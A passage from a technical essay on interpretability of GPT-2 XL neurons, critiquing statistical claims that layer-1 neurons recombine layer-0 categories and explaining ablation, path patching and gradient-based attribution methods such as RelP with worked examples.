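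The tests on individual pairs are less reliable. The difference was statistically significant in 81 percent of pairs, but the test treats every similarity as an independent observation. Six tokens produce 15 similarities, and a single unusual token affects five of them. The 9,007 pairs aren't independent either, since each layer-0 neuron is on average among the ten strongest sources of ten targets.

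The group argues that the taken tokens are alike because the target extracts a coherent part of the source's category through the connection between the two neurons. But the tokens could be alike even without a connection, because both neurons receive each token's embedding.

Suppose a token's activation in each neuron depended only on how far its embedding points along a direction specific to that neuron. All tokens on the source's list would then have a large component along the source's direction. If B is the usual dot product between the embeddings of two tokens, and m is the size of the shared component, this adds about m² to the dot product. Tokens on both lists also share a component along the target's direction. With the two directions at right angles, the dot products are roughly

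$$\text{source list: } B + m_{\text{source}}^2 \qquad\qquad \text{both lists: } B + m_{\text{source}}^2 + m_{\text{target}}^2$$

Tokens that meet two conditions are more alike than tokens that meet one, even if no information passes between the neurons.

Repeating the test on two neurons in the same layer, which cannot feed each other, would be one way to check this. If their shared tokens are also about .14 more alike than the rest of the list, the connection does not cause the difference. If the difference is much smaller, the group's explanation becomes more likely. OpenAI's public data would be enough for this test.

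Different forms of one word may also contribute to the difference. In one of the group's examples, "order", "ordered", "ordering" and "Ord" pass, while "want", "desire" and "needing" do not. In another, "ID", "id", "pid" and "IDA" pass. Forms of the same word tend to have similar embeddings, and a few of them could considerably raise the average similarity of a set of six or seven tokens. Merging the forms of each word before measuring similarity would show how much of the difference remains.

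### Two maps of the embedding space

Pichat and colleagues also examined whether taken and left tokens occupy different parts of the embedding space. They started with a principal-component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. For each pair, they analyzed the source's 100 core tokens, using each token's values on the 1,600 embedding dimensions and two added variables. One variable was 1 for taken tokens and 0 for left tokens, and the other was the reverse.

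These two variables were given extra weight to create an axis with the taken tokens at one end and the left tokens at the other. The charts show this axis, but the weighting produced it, so it cannot be evidence that taken and left tokens are naturally separate.

Across 950 cases, an average of 36 percent of the embedding dimensions that the group kept were on the side of this axis with the taken tokens, and 64 percent were on the side with the tokens left behind. The group interprets this as a sign that the target draws on certain embedding dimensions and not others. But any split of the tokens would divide the dimensions in a similar way. The two added variables are opposites, so a dimension that correlates positively with one must correlate negatively with the other. If the researchers had picked 22 tokens at random and called them taken (22 percent is the average share in these cases),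 each dimension would still have ended up on one side or the other.

The strength of the dimensions' alignment with the axis would be more informative, and that alignment is weak. The average scalar products are .065 for dimensions on the taken side and .118 for those on the left side. The correlation between an unrelated variable and a random split of 100 tokens averages about .08 in absolute value. The two quantities aren't quite the same, but a strong effect seems unlikely given this comparison.

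Each analysis also has only 100 tokens, far too few for this method. The group cites a rule of at least ten cases per variable, which would require about 16,000. They acknowledge that the usual conditions were only partly met and recommend caution.

Because of these limits, a second analysis used t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar tokens close together. This analysis omitted the two added variables, so nothing forced taken and left tokens apart. It divided each map into four quadrants and found the average position of the taken tokens and of the left tokens. In 87 percent of 1,610 pairs, the two averages were in different quadrants.

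If the two positions were independent and equally likely to be in any quadrant, they would differ 75 percent of the time. But they are not independent. If $n_T$ taken tokens have the average position $c_T$, and $n_L$ left tokens have the average position $c_L$, then

$$n_T\, c_T + n_L\, c_L = 100\, m$$

where m is the average position of all 100 tokens. The two averages must therefore lie on opposite sides of m, however the tokens are split. If the quadrants met exactly at m, random splits would always put the averages in diagonally opposite quadrants. The group found them diagonally opposite in only about 39 percent of cases, so the quadrants usually meet somewhere else, but the constraint still pushes the averages apart. Without results for random splits of the same maps, it is impossible to say whether 87 percent is high.

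### Comparing groups from different sources

In the restructuring study, Pichat and colleagues grouped each target's taken tokens by source and compared every pair of groups with at least six tokens each. Across 9,463 comparisons, the average similarity between tokens in different groups was .453, and similarity was below .5 in 72 percent of them. They call this "partial confluence", meaning that the groups are related but not identical.

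All these tokens are core tokens of the same target, so they would be somewhat alike whichever source they came from. The value of .453 is only slightly above a rough baseline from *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, where closeness scores between a target's core tokens and its groups of taken tokens averaged .399 to .427. The threshold of .5 has no special meaning.

A comparison with the clipping study suggests that different sources tend to share different parts of the target's category. Tokens in the same group of taken tokens have an average similarity of .537, against .453 for tokens in different groups, though the gap is only approximate because the two figures come from different sets of pairs. This pattern fits the research group's idea of complementation better than its idea of confluence. Repeating the comparison with random groups of the same size from the target's core tokens would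 show whether the gap depends on the sources.

The second analysis tests whether the taken tokens from a source have similar activations in it, as they would if the target responded to a particular band of the source's activation. The group calculated the average difference in activation between the taken tokens and compared it with the first quartile of the differences between all the source's core tokens. The first quartile is the value that a quarter of the differences fall below. The average was higher than the first quartile in 88 percent of the 9,007 cases, and the figure was the same for activations in the target. The group concludes that taken tokens are spread out and do not form a band.

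Almost any group of tokens would pass this test, because the average difference between two tokens' activations is normally well above the first quartile of such differences. The average is 2.5 times the first quartile if activations are spread evenly along a scale, and 3.5 times if they become exponentially rarer towards the top. In these cases, about 99 and 98 percent of random groups of six tokens, respectively, would count as spread out, and the percentages would be higher for larger groups.

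The observed 88 percent is lower than both. By this measure, taken tokens have somewhat more similar activations than random core tokens would, which is the opposite of the group's conclusion. Real activations won't follow either pattern exactly, so drawing random groups from each neuron's own list would be better.

The order of the tokens would be more informative than their spread. The more active a positively connected source is, the more it adds to the target's input, so a source acting alone would first pass on the tokens on which it is most active. If the target activates on a token where the source is less active but not on one where it is more active, something else must have affected the target. In the earlier worked example, "claim" activated the target and "patent" did not, although the stronger source was more active on "patent". The group attributes such cases to phasing, the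 joint activity of several sources. The embedding or attention could have the same effect.

The third analysis used GPT-4o to divide the core tokens of both sources and targets into five clusters each. It then measured how similar a source cluster was to a target cluster and subtracted the similarity of the source cluster's tokens to each other. The result was negative in 99.8 percent of 138,367 comparisons and averaged −.14. The paper calls this "categorical distancing" and takes it to mean that layer 1 divides up the tokens differently from layer 0.

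GPT-4o grouped tokens that belong together, so tokens in one cluster will almost always be more alike than tokens from two different clusters, even if source and target are identical. If both neurons had the same 100 core tokens in the same five clusters, each source cluster would match one target cluster and differ from the other four, so about 80 percent of comparisons would be negative. The real figure is higher, which confirms that the categories are not identical, but the small overlap between their lists had already established that. To tell whether the distance is large, the group would need to know how far apart a source's own clusters are.

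The group also counted the tokens that two clusters had in common. The average was 0.35 tokens, and in 98 percent of comparisons the overlap was less than a tenth of the source cluster's size. The identical neurons in the example would again score about 80 percent. The reported averages imply that a source cluster had about 16 tokens. Two random groups of that size would share 0.005 tokens on average, so 0.35 is about 65 times the chance level. This overlap is better evidence that the two layers have something in common than evidence of distance, which is how the group presents it.

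### Recombination or superposition

The Pichat group uses these results to explain polysemantic neurons. In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, they suggest that a neuron's category consists of parts of earlier neurons' categories. A neuron might respond to both whiskey and Croatia because one source supplies drinks and another supplies countries. The paper describes the neuron as a small vector space in which each group of tokens taken from a source is one dimension. These dimensions are not at right angles, because groups from different sources resemble each other.

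If the most active tokens belong to several of these groups at once, as the researchers propose, they should be closer to all the neuron's groups than less active tokens are.

The more common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property the model represents, such as a topic or a part of speech. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, so it would have room for only 1,600 features if each needed a direction at right angles to all the others. It has room for far more if the directions can be nearly at right angles. Among 50,000 random directions in 1,600 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two would be only about 0.15.

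The drawback is interference, because an active feature also registers slightly along the directions of other features. This stays manageable because only a few features are active at a time and the activation function can remove small or negative interference.

For example, a model can represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the cosine between any two is −0.5. When one feature has a strength of 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two. An activation function that sets negative numbers to zero then removes the interference. If two features are active together, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works best when features rarely occur together. Similarly, if a layer has more features than neurons, most features have to be spread over several neurons, and each neuron helps represent several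 features.

The group presents recombination as an alternative account that is compatible with superposition, and compares the two to the wave and particle descriptions in physics. Recombination describes where a neuron's mixture of tokens comes from, while superposition offers a reason training would produce a mixture at all. Adding up inputs cannot by itself explain why some neurons become polysemantic, because a neuron that responds only to legal words also adds up inputs from thousands of sources.

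Layer 0 is a problem for the recombination account. Its neurons receive no input from earlier neurons, yet many of them are polysemantic. The clusters of neuron 4664, for example, include countries, religious terms, family members and abbreviations, and those of neuron 3555 include footwear, headwear and body parts. In the group's measurements, neighbouring core tokens were even slightly less alike in layer 0 than in layer 1. If recombination also covers combining parts of the embedding and the attention output, it only means that a neuron adds up its inputs, which is true of every neuron in the model.

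The paper's evidence is also weak, because the most active core tokens were only slightly closer to the neuron's groups than the least active. The reported effect size means that a token from the top ten is closer than one from the bottom ten about 62 percent of the time. Part of this difference could come from comparing tokens with themselves. The score is a token's average similarity to all members of a group, and the paper does not mention excluding the token itself when it is a member. Its similarity to itself is 1, which would raise its score by about .05 in a group of ten. If the most active tokens are more often taken tokens, as the phasing hypothesis predicts, their scores would be raised this way more often.

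The paper also reports a principal-component analysis of how close core tokens are to their neuron's groups, averaged over 463 neurons with exactly four groups each. The first axis accounts for 93.5 percent of the variation, and tokens close to one group tend to be close to all of them. The second axis accounts for 4.8 percent and separates tokens that are closer to some groups than to others. The paper interprets the first axis as shared meaning and the second as polysemy. On this reading, polysemy plays only a small part, but averaging hundreds of neurons would remove most of the differences that make each of them polysemantic. The paper's plots of several single neurons show the same main trends.

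*Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* notes that Haider and colleagues (2025), working on other models, found that the concepts a polysemantic neuron responds to occupy separate ranges of its activation, with little overlap. The Pichat group, however, had found almost complete overlap between clusters in GPT-2 XL's first two layers.

The two explanations imply different results when a single source is switched off. If a polysemantic target neuron responds to countries because of one source and to drinks because of another, switching off the first should remove the response to countries and leave the response to drinks. If each feature is spread over many neurons, switching off one source should slightly change the target's activation on many kinds of token without removing either response.

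## Testing whether a connection carries the category

Neuron 3721 in layer 0 of GPT-2 XL and neuron 121 in layer 1 are strongly connected, and both are active on "allegedly", "claimed" and similar words. The two neurons could respond to the same words without either affecting the other. To find out whether neuron 121 responds to them because of neuron 3721, a researcher has to change neuron 3721's activation while the model runs and measure what happens to neuron 121. The usual method is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero or its average.

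### Three explanations for the shared tokens

Direct transmission is the simplest explanation. The source adds its write vector to the residual stream at "allegedly", which raises the target's input there.

The token embedding could also produce the overlap, because it reaches both neurons and could activate each separately, as when the embedding of "patent" supplied the input that the target lacked in the earlier worked example.

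Attention in layer 0 or layer 1 could also be responsible. In layer 0, it can bring in context from an earlier word such as "lawsuit", and this context reaches both neurons. In layer 1, it can read the source's output, transform it and add the result to the stream just before the target's MLP block. In that case, the source does influence the target, but the connection strength between them doesn't measure that influence.

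| Explanation | Source silenced | Only the direct route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transmission | Target falls on shared tokens | Target falls by about as much |
| Shared embedding | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Layer-0 attention feeds both neurons | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Layer-1 attention carries the source's output | Target falls on shared tokens | Little or no change |

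If silencing the source has no effect, varying the context can help distinguish the embedding's contribution to the target from attention's. The embedding of "allegedly" is the same in every sentence, so if the target is active on the word only in reports about trials, attention must be contributing.

Several explanations can be partly true of one pair, so the test should estimate how much each route contributes. A source neuron in layer 0 has no information that the target lacks, because its activation depends only on the embedding, the position and layer-0 attention, all of which also reach the target directly. But the source can add a nonlinear step. Its activation can stay near zero until the word and its context together exceed a threshold, which a weighted sum of the same inputs cannot do.

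### Splitting the target's input

The test needs four groups of tokens, taken from text not used to choose the pair of neurons. Tokens in the first group, such as "allegedly", belong to both neurons' categories. Those in the second activate only the source neuron, as "defendant" apparently does, and those in the third activate only the target, as "rumor" may. The fourth group contains unrelated words of similar frequency.

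For each occurrence, the researcher splits the target's input into the contributions of the embedding, the position, the two attention steps and every layer-0 neuron. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, use this split to rank everything that feeds a neuron. In the notation used for connection strength, the relevance of a source neuron is

$$R = c^2\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{a}{s}\right)$$

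where c is the connection strength, a the source's activation and s the normalisation scale. The variance is there because a source with a constant activation works like a bias and cannot help the target tell tokens apart.

This ranking can undervalue sources whose categories are rare. Suppose a source has an activation of 3 on one token in a thousand and 0 elsewhere, and the scale is always 1. Its variance is about 0.009. A second source with the same connection strength, whose activation varies across all tokens with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a variance of 0.04 and ranks higher. Yet the first source contributes much more on the rare tokens. A researcher interested in legal words should therefore compare contributions on legal words as well as across all text.

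### Silencing the source

The researcher next replaces the source's activation with a reference value ā, such as zero, and runs the model again. Apart from a slight change in the normalisation scale, the loss of the direct route lowers the target's input by

$$\frac{(a-\bar a)\,c}{s}$$

In the earlier "court" example, setting the source to zero lowers the target's input by 0.6. If the input was 2, it falls to 1.4, and the activation falls by a third, from 1.95 to 1.29. If the input was 0.4, it falls to −0.2, and the activation falls from 0.26 to −0.08, which eliminates the target's response. Because the same contribution can look minor or decisive depending on what else feeds into the target, the researcher should report the change in input as well as the change in activation.

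If the source transmits the category directly, the target's activation should decrease on "allegedly" and stay the same on "rumor". The target's input should also decrease on "defendant", but its activation will hardly change if it was already inactive. If the activation decreases by a similar amount on unrelated words, the source raises the target's activation on words in general and doesn't carry a category.

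### Blocking only the direct route

Silencing the source also changes the input to layer-1 attention, and path patching separates this effect from the direct one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, developed path patching to trace how GPT-2 small predicts the correct name, "Mary", at the end of a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands someone a drink. They took an attention head's output from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, substituted it only along chosen routes, and let the model recompute everything downstream. They worked backwards from the prediction in this way and found a circuit of 26 heads.

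To test a pair of neurons, the researcher subtracts (a − ā)w from the copy of the stream that goes to the target and leaves the stream itself unchanged. Layer-1 attention and all the other neurons still receive their normal input, so any fall in the target's activation comes from the direct route alone.

Between neighbouring layers, this doesn't require a second run. Nothing changes the stream between layer-1 attention and the target, so the researcher can calculate the result exactly from the recorded stream, the source's activation and the weights. One pass through a body of text would give the direct effect for all 64,000 pairs from the Pichat group. Only the effect through attention requires running the model again. Silencing the source only at "allegedly", and then throughout the text, would also show whether attention brings in the source's output from earlier words.

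### Restoring the route alone

The reverse test starts with the source silenced everywhere and restores only its direct contribution to the target. If most of the lost activation returns, the direct route is enough to explain the loss. If little returns, the effect passed through attention.

The restored value has to come from the same token in the unmodified run. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. Its experiment removed the attention heads thought to handle negation, which made the model less sensitive to "not". Patching activations back into those heads moved the model even further from its original behaviour. The paper attributes this to evidence injected from affirmative sentences, but still concludes that the heads are causally responsible. The result shows that the heads can influence the output, but patching didn't restore the original behaviour,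 so it doesn't show that they normally supply the model's sensitivity to negation.

Transplanting an activation from a different input can still be useful if the researcher predicts a specific result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests this on questions with an intermediate answer. One question requires identifying Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, to reach the correct answer, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is Simba made the model favour Simba over Scar. The median change in output score was +4.1 for the intermediate answers and −3.7 for the correct ones. Zeroing a separately chosen group of neurons lowered the correct answer's score more, by 5.4, but raised the intermediate answer's score less, by 2.7. A drop in the correct answer's score alone is therefore weaker evidence about what neurons carry than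 a shift towards a predicted alternative. The paper attributes part of the effect of copying activations to general disruption.

A similar test on GPT-2 XL would run the model on an unrelated word, but replace the source neuron's contribution to the target neuron with the one it makes on "allegedly". If the connection is positive, the target's input is guaranteed to rise. The test would show whether it rises enough to activate the target. For many pairs of neurons it probably doesn't, because the target's other inputs still come from the unrelated word.

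### Which neurons to compare with

One comparison uses layer-0 neurons that share as many core tokens with the target as the supposed source does, but have weak connections to it. If such neurons are common, shared tokens are poor evidence that a connection matters. Their direct effects will be small by definition, since direct effect is proportional to connection strength, so measuring them is mainly a check on the code. Their total effects are more informative, because if silencing a weakly connected neuron lowers the target's activation as much as silencing the supposed source, the influence travels through attention.

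The other comparison uses random neurons with the same output size, which is the length of the write vector multiplied by the activation on the tested tokens. Matching only the vector's length would make the test too easy, because most random neurons are inactive on legal words and silencing them would have no effect. If too few neurons match, the researcher can instead subtract vectors of the right length in random directions. These typically have a cosine of about 0.025 with the read vector, so a source with a cosine of 0.2 should have around eight times the effect.

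Studies of a model's output often use random neurons as controls. *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (2024) reports that GPT-2 XL scored 0.51 on a task about associations between sound and gender. Removing the five neurons most relevant to the task lowered the score to 0.34, and removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.03. Removing five random neurons gave a score of 0.52. In the Simba experiment, patching 12 random neurons never changed an answer in 32 attempts. These controls rule out that removing any few neurons would do the same damage. Neither study explicitly matches the random neurons to the selected ones for output size, and neither measures the effect on a particular later neuron.

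### Zero, average or borrowed values

The choice of reference value can change the result. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) lists the three usual options: zero, the average over a sample of prompts, and a value drawn at random from recorded activations.

Zero ablation can exaggerate a source's role in the category. Suppose the source's activation averages 0.8 on ordinary text and 2 on legal words, and c/s is 0.5. Zero ablation lowers the target's input by 1 on legal words and by 0.4 on an average token. Training may have adjusted the target's bias to account for that constant 0.4, which has nothing to do with legal words. Mean ablation lowers the input by 0.6 on legal words and, on average, leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation for this reason, having found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

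The effect of replacing a source neuron's activation with an average depends on the text used to compute that average. An average over court reports will be close to the source's activation on legal words, so the ablation will remove almost nothing. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three different names, since an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurred twice. The average may also be a value the neuron never takes. If a source's activation is 4 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, replacing both values with 2 could leave the target active on every token or on none.

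When a source neuron is active only on one rare word, its average activation is close to zero, so the choice hardly matters. This may be true of many single-word neurons in layer 0.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They compare a neuron's activation on a prompt, a, with its activation on a matched prompt of the opposite kind, a′. For a replacement value v, the dose is

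$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it midway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 swaps it for its value on the other prompt. If the source neuron's activation is 3 on "allegedly" and 1 on "actually" in an otherwise identical sentence, replacing the 3 with the neuron's general average of 1.2 is a dose of −0.8. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −2, well beyond the swap. "Removing" a neuron may therefore mean quite different changes to its activation in different studies.

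### Compensation and duplicates

A small effect can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, then removed all of them at once. The model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. Someone who relied on that result alone would have concluded that the original heads didn't matter.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such compensation often exists before the ablation. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they changed the activation of one or two neurons that strongly influence whether the model judges a statement true. They then measured 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights. Of these, 68 responded in proportion to the size of the change, and 52 of the 68 counteracted the original neurons. These 52 already did so in the unmodified model, so an ablation also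 removes what they were opposing. The proportion would probably differ among other directions, since the researchers had selected ones associated with words for truth and falsity.

Compensation should be a minor problem for the GPT-2 XL pairs if the researcher measures the target's own activation. The other layer-0 neurons run in parallel with the source, so removing it can't affect them. Only layer-1 attention and the normalisation scale can change before the target, and path patching holds the attention output fixed. If the researcher measures the model's next-word prediction, all 47 layers after the source's layer can compensate.

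The bigger risk is that a target gets its input from many near-duplicate sources. Removing any one of them then barely changes the target's response, so the researcher should also silence similar sources as a group. The opposite error occurs when a target needs two sources to become active. Removing either one eliminates the whole response, so adding the two effects together gives 200 percent of it.

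Wang's communication map of GPT-2 small used only the model's weights to pick out a group of 30 attention heads, including the five known to copy repeated text. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy, while fixing only the five known heads removed 61 percent. The median loss for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer was 1.9 percent. The other 25 heads had seemed nearly irrelevant when tested one at a time. Wang tested few neurons in this way and describes the map as showing which connections are possible, not which ones the model uses.

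### No published test of the GPT-2 XL pairs

The Pichat group bases its account on layer-0 to layer-1 neuron pairs in GPT-2 XL, but no one appears to have published an ablation of these pairs. Calculating the direct effects would take only one pass through the model, so compute is unlikely to be the obstacle.

Knittel and Pfister come closest to this test, using models from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, as well as Qwen2.5. For each target neuron, they kept the inputs with the highest relevance scores and replaced all the others with their averages. A small subset of earlier neurons and attention outputs closely reproduced the target's activations. When they did this to every layer at once, the model's predictions stayed about as good, provided they didn't remove too many inputs. Neurons also depended more on nearby layers than on distant ones.

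This result makes it more plausible that a few strong sources can shape a target's category. But it is averaged over ordinary text, so a neuron's response to rare legal words hardly affects it. The subset that reproduces a target can also include attention outputs, and the embedding reaches the target too. To test the Pichat group's account, someone would have to repeat the experiment on the tokens each pair shares, removing only the ten sources.

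The study by Ahmad and colleagues is the best evidence that connection strength predicts causal influence. They measured how well each later direction aligned with the write vector of the neurons they had changed, relative to 2,000 random directions in the same layer. In every model, better alignment correlated with a larger measured effect (rank correlations of .55 to .82). Alignment predicted how much a direction mattered in the unmodified model about as well, so part of the correlation may arise because some directions are important in general. Alignment also didn't predict the sign of the effect. The study looked at later layers of newer models, and the signal was a judgement about truth rather than a token category.

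### What interventions on other neurons have found

Gurnee and colleagues tested three roles for neurons that recur across separately trained GPT-2 models, using quite different kinds of evidence. From the weights, they found neurons in the last layers whose write vectors lower the scores of a coherent group of tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis. They didn't ablate these neurons, but they observed that the neurons are far more active when the next token is in the suppressed group. They suggest that the neurons are active when such a token is plausible but uncertain.

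Gurnee and colleagues tested a neuron that changes the model's confidence, neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, by fixing its activation at various values. They did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations of neuron 945 made the model's predictions much more spread out but hardly changed the rank of the correct next token. The random neurons had no comparable effect. Gurnee and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model normally uses the neuron to express uncertainty, and in some cases a higher activation made the predictions less spread out.

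The earlier example of a layer-4 neuron that reduces the output of a layer-5 attention head is the most relevant, because the experiment tested one neuron's direct effect on one later component. The researchers used the weights to choose the neuron in its layer that should most strongly direct the head's attention to the start marker. They then removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input alone, at random tokens in the second half of each text. The result matched the prediction from the weights, and they give five more examples. The same design would work for a source and target neuron, measuring the target's activation instead of the head's output.

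Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, zeroed the recurring neurons in five versions of GPT-2 small. Although these are only about 5 percent of all neurons, removing them changed the predictions substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer (layer 0). This is consistent with later layers depending on layer-0 neurons, but it doesn't show which later neurons do. The paper also reports that removing all the other neurons changed very little. That is hard to believe of 95 percent of a model's neurons, so it would be best to wait for a replication.

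### Attention heads that activate neurons

Neurons such as the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large promote one particular next token. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) looked for the attention heads that activate these neurons. The researchers took the 20 prompts that most strongly activated each neuron and calculated the dot product of every earlier head's output with the neuron's read vector. They counted a head as active if its dot product was more than two standard deviations above the average.

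Some attention heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One head activated the neuron for "as" after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not in "such as". The neuron was highly active in both cases, so different inputs must have produced the same response. Attention therefore supplied part of the neuron's category, which a list of the neuron's top tokens would not reveal.

To check the result, Neo and colleagues zeroed individual heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active, and the difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 sizes they tested (p was about 2 × 10⁻²³ in GPT-2 Large). But the drops were small compared with the original probabilities, perhaps because other heads have the same effect. More importantly, the experiment measured the token's probability, not the neuron's activation. A head can raise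 a token's score without going through the neuron, so blocking only the route from head to neuron would have been a better test.

### Looking for categories in whole layers

In *Beyond Individual Facts*, Burger, Hu and Le (2024) asked whether GPT-2 models store related facts in the same layers. They used about 120,000 facts covering 34 concepts, which vary in breadth, from the American crow to all organisms with complex cells, and in subject, from the human circulatory system to car brakes. Their method was causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, restores one layer's original output and measures how far the correct answer recovers.

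In GPT-2 XL, the ranking of layers by importance was similar for different groups of birds, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and almost as similar between birds and dogs, at 0.79. Birds and dogs both had a correlation of only 0.11 with a set of miscellaneous facts. The most important MLP layer was layer 5 for the American crow, layer 4 for its genus, layer 16 for the crow family and layer 15 for birds as a class, which follows no obvious order. Burger and colleagues conclude that broad types of knowledge have similar patterns across layers, but that individual subcategories don't have distinct locations.

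This isn't evidence for or against direct transmission between neurons. Two categories could use separate neurons in the same 6,400-neuron layer, and a test of whole layers would not distinguish them. Recalling a fact about crows is also a different task from recognising the token "crow". The results are, however, evidence against each category having its own layer.

### A neuron that indicates without causing

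A neuron can be active in a clear pattern and still have almost no effect on the model's predictions. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives an example from layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the last of its 12 layers. When neuron 2123 is highly active, which happens on 11.3 percent of tokens, several other neurons in the layer are nearly always active too. Balogh interprets this as a routing system for difficult tokens. Yet setting neuron 2123 to zero changes perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1 percent. Balogh calls the neuron a readout of the routing decision rather than its cause.

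Balogh also zeroed three groups of these neurons:

| Neurons set to zero | Share of the group's output on difficult tokens | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "Core" neurons | 54% | +0.2% |
| 10 "Differentiators" | 23% | +1.3% |
| 5 "Specialists" | 4% | −0.3% |
| All 20 | 81% | +2.1% |

Removing the five Core neurons, which contribute most of the output, has little effect on average, but it raises perplexity by 2.4 percent on the least predictable tokens and lowers it by 0.4 percent on the most predictable. A test of neuron 121 that averaged over all tokens could also miss the contribution of that neuron's source. Removing all 20 neurons does more damage than the separate results combined, which is another reason to silence sources in groups.

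These neurons are in the model's last layer, so no later neurons receive their output. Results can also differ between models of the same family. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), zeroing neurons associated with the person or thing performing an action reduced performance by 9.4 percent in GPT-2 Small but by 0.8 percent in GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 XL has more than four times as many parameters as GPT-2 Medium, so neither figure is a safe guide to what silencing neuron 3721 would do.

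## Tracing neuron-to-neuron paths for a particular input

Ablation works well for testing a suspected connection, but it is slow for finding unsuspected ones. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, giving about 102 billion possible source–target pairs at every token. Attention adds more, because it can link a neuron at one token to a neuron at a later one. Arora and colleagues therefore use attribution, which estimates every neuron's contribution to a prediction from one backward pass. They keep the neurons with the largest contributions, ablate the rest and check whether the model makes the same prediction.

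### The same connection in different texts

A connection of fixed strength can have different effects in different texts, especially when the target is a gated neuron, as in Llama.

Suppose a source neuron has an activation of 2 and the normalisation scale is 1. Its connection strength is 0.3 to the target neuron's gate and 0.5 to the target's second input, so it adds 0.6 to the gate input and 1 to the second input. If the rest of the stream adds 1.4 to the gate input and 0.5 to the second input, the totals are 2 and 1.5, and the target's activation is Swish(2) × 1.5, or 2.64. In another text, the rest of the stream might add −2.6 to the gate input instead. The gate input is then −2 and the target's activation is −0.36, although the source's activation and both connection strengths are unchanged.

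Connection strength also measures only the path within one token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their follow-up *ADAG*, traced the strongest activations of 128 random neurons in each layer of the chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the activations well only in the first three layers, so the first two layers of GPT-2 XL are probably among the easiest places to explain a neuron from nearby tokens. More than half of the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a next-word prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

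### Activation times gradient

The gradient of an output score with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the score changes as the neuron's activation changes. One backward pass gives this rate for every neuron. If the score rises by 0.2 per unit of activation and the activation is 3, the neuron's attribution is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

In a linear model, this would be exactly what the neuron contributed. A transformer isn't linear, and a gradient describes only very small changes, so multiplying it by a large activation can give a badly wrong answer. Arora and colleagues reduce the problem by freezing three quantities at the values they have on the text in question:

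| Part of the model | Calculation | Frozen quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / s | The scale s |
| Attention | Sum of A × v over earlier tokens | The attention pattern A, which sets how much each token counts |
| Gate | Swish(z) = z × σ(z) | σ(z), a number between 0 and 1 |

These quantities are frozen only in the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. Freezing them makes attention and normalisation linear, but a gated neuron still multiplies two inputs. Without a correction, each input would get full credit for the product, and the contributions would add up to twice the neuron's activation. Halving the gradient at each multiplication makes them add up to the activation itself.

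The method is called RelP, for relevance patching. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, derived it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining the outputs of neural networks. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to single MLP neurons and the edges between them. The attribution of a neuron v is

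$$R_v = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where m is the quantity to explain, such as the output score of "have" minus that of "has". The change Δv is the difference between the neuron's activation on the text and on a contrasting text. Without a contrasting text, it is simply the activation.

The score for an edge from source s to target t uses the same idea, with the target's activation in place of the output:

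$$E_{s\to t} = v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}, \qquad F_{s\to t} = \frac{E_{s\to t}}{v_t}\,R_t$$

E is an estimate of how much of the target neuron's activation comes from the source neuron. The attribution flow, F, is the source's share of the target multiplied by the target's own attribution. It measures how much of the final prediction passes along the edge. To measure the direct effect, the method blocks the gradient through any MLP layers between the two neurons. The gradient can still flow through attention, so an edge can connect neurons at different tokens.

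### One edge, calculated four ways

In the first text of the earlier example, the gate input is 2 and the second input is 1.5. The frozen quantity σ(2) is 0.881, so the edge score is

$$E = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.881 \times (0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 2) = 1.28$$

The calculation attributes 1.28 of the target's activation of 2.64, or 48 percent, to the source and the other 1.37 to the rest of the stream. If the target adds 0.4 to the output score, the flow along this edge is 0.19. In the second text, the same calculation gives −0.07.

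Other methods give quite different numbers for the first text:

| Method | Source's effect on the target |
|---|---|
| RelP | 1.28 |
| Activation times the ordinary gradient | 2.74 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 2.15 |
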